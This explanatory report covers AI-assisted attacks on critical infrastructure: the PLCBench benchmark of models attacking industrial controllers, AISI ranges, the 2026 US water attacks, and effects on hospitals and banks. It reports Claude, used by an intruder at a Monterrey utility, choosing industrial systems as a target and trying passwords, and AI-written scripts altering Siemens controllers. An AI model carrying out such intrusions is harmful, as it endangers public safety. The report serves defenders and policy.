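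AI models could supply some of the missing knowledge. *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this by connecting four commercial programmable logic controllers to simulations of four physical processes. Each model could reach a controller over the network and received a description of the process and the harmful state to bring about. It was not told how the controller communicated or which stored values mattered. The benchmark scored how far each attempt got by applying fixed rules to network and process records, so a model could not earn credit just by claiming success.

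Five models made 240 attempts and succeeded in 75 (31%), including at least one success for every combination of controller and process. In 98 attempts, the model never got valid data from the controller. In another 62, it changed a value the process depended on but could not keep the process in the harmful state long enough. Once a model had changed such a value, it succeeded 55% of the time (75 of 137 attempts). This rate was 64% when the model could see detailed readings from the process and 44% when it saw less, so an intruder who can also watch the operators' screens is probably more dangerous.

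These results weaken the argument that industrial processes are too unfamiliar for an outsider with AI to disrupt. However, the simulations were simplified, and every attempt began with the controller already within reach. A real plant may also have mechanical safety devices and staff who notice something is wrong.

AISI's industrial range, Cooling Tower, tests more of the route into a plant. The first version of Mythos Preview could not complete it, but the model got stuck in the range's ordinary office systems, so AISI did not conclude that it was bad with industrial equipment. The newer version was the first model to complete Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. As on The Last Ones, the model started inside an undefended network.

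### Attacks on water and industry in 2026

On 26 and 27 July 2026, five months into a war between the United States and Iran, hackers attacked more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the attacks affected utilities in at least 12 states. CISA later counted more than 100 internet-exposed water systems that had been attacked that month, according to SC Media's *Over 100 US water utilities had cyberattacks in July, says CISA*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that US intelligence agencies thought Iran was probably responsible but had not reached a definite conclusion.

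The attackers' method was simple. They reached PLCs over the internet, often through a cellular modem, and changed the devices' addresses and passwords so that operators lost sight or control of their equipment. According to the FBI and EPA, some utilities had flooding or lost pressure, which can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes. Clayton County in Georgia told residents to boil their water but lifted the notice within hours, after tests showed the water was safe. Staff at two New Jersey utilities switched to manual operation, and customers had water throughout.

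SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* reports that CISA found no significant disruption to water service. NPR's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* reports that Rob Lee, head of the industrial security company Dragos, could not recall another attack with operational impact on so many targets at once. These statements are compatible because many utilities lost control of equipment, but their staff could often keep the water running by hand.

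The FBI and EPA did not report any use of AI in the July attacks. Three weeks later, on 19 August, they issued *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) with the NSA, CISA and the Department of Energy. It reported that unidentified attackers were using AI to write scripts that could read and change a Siemens controller's memory and program. The attackers looked for poorly protected controllers that were exposed to the internet, and disguised the scripts as ordinary monitoring tools. Their main targets were manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and commercial buildings.

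The agencies think the attackers were studying their targets and testing their tools in preparation for later disruption. The advisory does not describe any damage or explain how investigators knew that AI had written the scripts. It lists known flaws and weak passwords as the ways in. Siemens agreed that no new flaws were involved and said misconfiguration or insecure operation may have been to blame, according to Smart Industry's *U.S. agencies report cybercriminals used AI-generated code to crack Siemens PLCs*. More worryingly, the targeted controllers include models built for safety functions, which are meant to stop a process before it hurts someone.

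Greig (2026), in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*, reports that Brian Proctor, whose company Frenos tests the security of industrial systems, calls this activity the first half of an attack and says the second half takes little effort. The *PLCBench* results suggest the second half is still difficult, since the models failed almost half the time even after changing a value that mattered. However, an attacker with many targets can tolerate failures.

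The best-documented AI-assisted attempt to reach industrial controls took place at a water and drainage utility in the Monterrey area, one of the victims of the Mexican thefts of December 2025 to February 2026. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* reports that Claude explored the utility's office network, found a server linking that network to the industrial systems, and identified it as a valuable target, although the attacker had shown no previous interest in industrial equipment. Claude studied the manufacturer's documentation and tried a long list of likely passwords. None worked, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker got into the control systems.

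Dragos concluded that current models had given intruders no new ways to attack industrial systems, but had helped those in an office network notice such systems behind it. That judgement is based on a model older than Mythos Preview. It fits what happened at the utility, where a single login page with a decent password was enough to stop the attacker. An attacker with a model that could find an unknown flaw in that server might have got in without the password.

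Iranian hackers have been learning to do more than lock operators out. ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026) summarises research that the security company Palo Alto Networks published on 30 November. The group CyberAv3ngers, which defaced operators' screens in 2023, spent 18 months collecting equipment-makers' software and learning to rewrite control programs and falsify the readings that operators see. It got in through controllers on the open internet, without needing a zero-day. Geller's *Iran-linked hackers renew targeting of water, energy utilities* (2026) reports that the group has begun a new campaign against American and British water and energy systems and has moved on to sabotaging computers used for safety. AI might shorten this kind of preparation considerably, but that is an inference from the tests.

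### Colonial Pipeline: a stoppage that began in the office

An attack can stop a physical service without touching its controls. On 7 May 2021, the ransomware group DarkSide encrypted office computers at Colonial Pipeline, which carries about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast. The intruders had used a stolen password to log in to an old remote-access account that did not require a second login step. Investigators found no evidence that they had reached the pipeline's control systems.

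Colonial shut the pipeline down itself because it did not know how far the intruders had got. It began restarting the pipeline after five days. By then drivers had rushed to fill their tanks and thousands of petrol stations had run dry. The company paid a ransom of about $4.4 million in bitcoin, of which the US Justice Department later recovered about $2.3 million.

DarkSide used the skills that AISI's office-network ranges measure, which AI models now have. It did not need to know how a pipeline works. An operator can reduce this risk by keeping its office and control networks properly separate and being able to confirm within hours that the separation held. Otherwise, it may have to shut down a service that the attackers never reached.

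### Hospitals

Harm from cyberattacks is easier to measure in hospitals than in most sectors, because hospitals record what happens to their patients. *Hacked to Pieces?* (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, 2023) linked ransomware attacks on US hospitals to records from Medicare, the public insurance scheme that mainly covers people over 65. In the first week of an attack, the number of patients treated fell by 17 to 25%. Among patients already in hospital when an attack began, deaths rose from about 3 in 100 to about 4 in 100. The researchers estimated that attacks between 2016 and 2021 killed 42 to 67 Medicare patients. They could not count the deaths of younger patients, or of people who went elsewhere and arrived too late.

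A ransomware attack on one hospital can also strain the hospitals around it. When ransomware disabled a San Diego hospital group for about a month in 2021, Dameff and colleagues studied two nearby emergency departments that had not been attacked. Compared with the four weeks before, ambulance arrivals rose by 35% and the median wait rose from 21 to 31 minutes. The number of patients who left without seeing a doctor rose from 158 to 360, and the number of confirmed strokes rose from 22 to 47. This was one attack in one city during the pandemic, so other causes may have contributed, but the timing and the kinds of patients fit what doctors would expect when ambulances have to go elsewhere.

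The San Diego patients could go to other hospitals. If a gang used one new flaw to disable every hospital in a region, diverting ambulances to nearby hospitals would not help. The harm would grow faster than the number of hospitals attacked, though no study has measured this.

An attack on a supplier can cause a similar regional failure. In June 2024, ransomware hit Synnovis, which runs blood tests for several large London hospitals. Hospitals postponed more than 10,000 outpatient appointments and 1,700 planned procedures. A year later, one of the hospital trusts confirmed that a patient had died unexpectedly during the disruption and that a long wait for a blood test result was one of the contributing factors.

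An attack on a single supplier can disrupt health care across a whole country, as happened with Change Healthcare in 2024. The company, part of UnitedHealth, processes about 15 billion US health-care transactions a year, including insurance claims and prescriptions. On 12 February 2024, intruders used stolen login details to enter a remote-access system that had no second login step. They launched ransomware nine days later. Pharmacies could not check patients' insurance, and hospitals could not get paid. In an American Hospital Association survey of nearly 1,000 hospitals, 94% reported financial damage and 74% reported direct effects on patient care, such as delays in approving treatment.

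UnitedHealth paid a $22 million ransom. The gang's leaders kept the money instead of paying the affiliate who had carried out the attack, and a second group then demanded payment for the same data. The attack affected about 190 million people's records and cost UnitedHealth about $3 billion in 2024. The intruders did not use AI or, as far as is known, a software flaw. In an attack like this, a Mythos-class model would mainly help intruders find a way into suppliers that do protect their logins.

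### Banks

Large banks have more security staff than almost any hospital or water utility, and they patch faster. Their particular weakness is that they depend on each other's payments and often on the same suppliers. The work of financial authorities suggests that one bank's security is therefore not enough. US officials met the heads of large banks in April 2026, the month Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

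Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York modelled an attack that stops a bank from sending payments for a day while it still receives them. Money builds up at that bank, and others run short. If the victim is one of the five most active US banks, an average of 38% of the network is affected, according to *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2021). Banks that fear a shortage may hold back their own payments, which makes the shortage worse. The researchers also found that interrupting enough small banks at once could impair much of the system, and that shared suppliers could connect banks with no other links. These results come from simulations using real payment data, and no attack has yet had these effects.

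The International Monetary Fund's *Global Financial Stability Report* of April 2024 found that almost a fifth of reported cyber incidents in the previous two decades had affected financial firms. Most direct losses were small, but the size of extreme losses had more than quadrupled since 2017, to $2.5 billion. The IMF warned that an attack could cause a run on a bank or interrupt payments, and that firms' reliance on a few technology suppliers made simultaneous failures more likely. British rules that took effect in January 2025 let the Treasury name such suppliers as critical, so that the Bank of England and other regulators can supervise them directly.

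Smaller versions of these failures have happened. In November 2023, ransomware at the US arm of the Chinese bank ICBC disrupted trading in US government bonds, and staff had to send trade details by messenger on a USB stick. In July 2024, an attack on the Indian supplier C-Edge cut off retail payments at nearly 300 small banks until the next day. That month, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike also crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including some at banks, hospitals and airlines. The crash was an accident, but an attacker who took over a similar supplier could reach the same kinds of machines.

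A flaw in common banking software would let an attacker with a Mythos-class model break into many banks at once. Defenders have good reason to search that software first, since one repair by the supplier protects every bank that installs it. Early access to such a model should therefore help banks more than utilities, because utility plants may take a year to install a repair even though their suppliers can publish it just as quickly.

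### Ransom now or disruption later

A criminal gang that uses an AI model to break into power and water companies will want to be paid before the companies find it. It has no reason to learn how the turbines work, because encrypting the billing system may be enough, and it wants each victim to recover after paying. Too much disruption is also bad for its business. After DarkSide's attack led Colonial to stop its pipeline, the gang announced that it wanted to make money and not cause problems for society, and it closed within about a week under pressure from the authorities. A gang can still cause a national disruption by mistake, and gangs that use AI to attack more companies will do so more often.

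A state preparing for a crisis would hide its access to networks, as Volt Typhoon did, but it would gradually lose that access as companies changed passwords and replaced equipment. If it started with access to 100 networks and lost 5% of what remained each month (an invented figure), it would have about 29 left after two years. A model that could quickly find new ways in would let the state replace lost access, or wait until much closer to the crisis to break in, which would lower the risk of discovery.

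A state that attacks would want to cause many failures at once, because repair crews are scarce. If ten engineers can each restore one site a day, ten damaged sites take a day to restore and 100 take ten days. A utility may also have enough staff to run a few pumping stations by hand, but not all of them for weeks. Whether a state attacks depends mostly on whether it fears retaliation, and a better model doesn't remove that fear.

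Iran's presumed attacks in July fit neither description well. The hackers used their access during a war, made no demands in exchange for restoring service, and caused brief, easily noticed disruptions. Ryan Whelan of the consultancy Accenture told Cybersecurity Dive that part of the aim was probably to create fear.

### What governments ask operators to do

The cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, known as the Five Eyes, addressed company leaders together on 22 June 2026. Advanced AI would transform attack and defence within months rather than years, they warned in NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). They asked leaders to:

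- disconnect systems that don't need outside connections
- install patches faster, including on operational systems with long update cycles
- deal with equipment that no longer has support
- limit who can reach critical systems and require strong logins
- rehearse their response to a break-in and assume that one will happen

The agencies also urged organisations to use AI for defence, and acknowledged that none of the five actions is new. The statement includes no deadlines or funding, and the second and third actions are the hardest for a plant that stops once a year or a hospital with a ten-year-old scanner. The first and last are more realistic. The July attacks support both, because the attackers needed controllers reachable from the internet, and the harm depended partly on whether staff could run the equipment by hand.

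Power, water and health-care organisations were among the roughly 150 that joined Project Glasswing in June. Anthropic's published totals cover open-source projects and partners as a whole, so they don't show what utilities or hospitals found or fixed. The new members are also few compared with the more than 150,000 water and wastewater systems that, according to NPR, exist in the United States alone. Many of those systems are too small to employ anyone who could act on a long list of flaws.

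Other programmes offer people and equipment. DEF CON Franklin, a project that began at a hackers' conference, sends volunteer specialists to small water utilities. After the July attacks, New York State announced $9 million in grants for risk assessments, firewalls and separated networks. The National Association of Water Companies wants Congress to create a body that would develop common security standards, like the one that helps regulate the power industry. For a small utility, the cheapest improvement is often to find the forgotten modem and put a secure gateway in front of it. A gateway would have kept the July attackers from reaching the controller directly.
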